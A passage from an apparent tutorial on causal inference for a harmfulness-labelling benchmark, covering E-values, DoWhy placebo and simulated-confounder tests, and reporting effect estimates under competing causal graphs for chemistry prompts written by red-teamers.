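The E-value for the chemistry result is 1.8. Allowing for sampling error, an even weaker confounder could explain the result, because the 95% confidence interval for the risk ratio starts at about 1.10, which has an E-value of only 1.4. The writer's aim could plausibly be a strong enough confounder, since requests to make a substance may well be labelled harmful twice as often as requests to understand it. The team therefore can't dismiss the chemist's doubt about the missing arrow.

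An E-value can't show whether a confounder of the required strength exists. People who know the benchmark have to judge that, and a comparison helps, such as "could anything you didn't record matter half as much as the source?" The E-value also accounts only for confounding. If a team kept only prompts that some model had refused, this selection could produce a large risk ratio, and so a large E-value, without any confounder.

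The DoWhy library can run a placebo test, which replaces the feature with random values and checks that the estimated effect falls to zero. This is good for finding programming mistakes, but passing it doesn't show that the team adjusted for the right variables. Random phrasing has no common cause with the label, so the estimate would be about zero even if the team had forgotten to adjust for the source. Sharma and colleagues nevertheless describe such tests as able to detect errors in any part of an analysis, including the choice of adjustment set. DoWhy's option to add an artificial common cause of varying strength is more relevant to missing confounders, since it shows how quickly the estimate changes with that strength.

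### Reporting results under every plausible graph

If several graphs pass the tests and the team can't choose between them from its records, it should publish an estimate for each and state what information would show which graph is right. It shouldn't average the estimates. If the fork and the chain are both possible for the 1,000 prompts, the effect is either zero or 48 points, and an average of 24 would be wrong under both graphs.

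Suppose the chemistry team classifies every prompt by aim, and adjusting for aim as well as source and substance reduces the effect of a chemical name from 10 points to 4. If aim had no link to the choice of name, the extra adjustment should have made no difference beyond chance, so that graph is probably wrong. Two graphs remain:

| Link between aim and name | Total effect of the name | Effect of the name with the aim held fixed |
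|---|---|---|
| Aim affects the choice of name | 4 points | 4 points |
| Name affects the aim | 10 points | 4 points |

The team would have to ask the red-teamers how they chose their words to find out which total effect is right. But it can decide whether a glossary for annotators is worthwhile without knowing this, because annotators' reaction to the name itself accounts for 4 points under either graph, and that is the most a glossary could remove.
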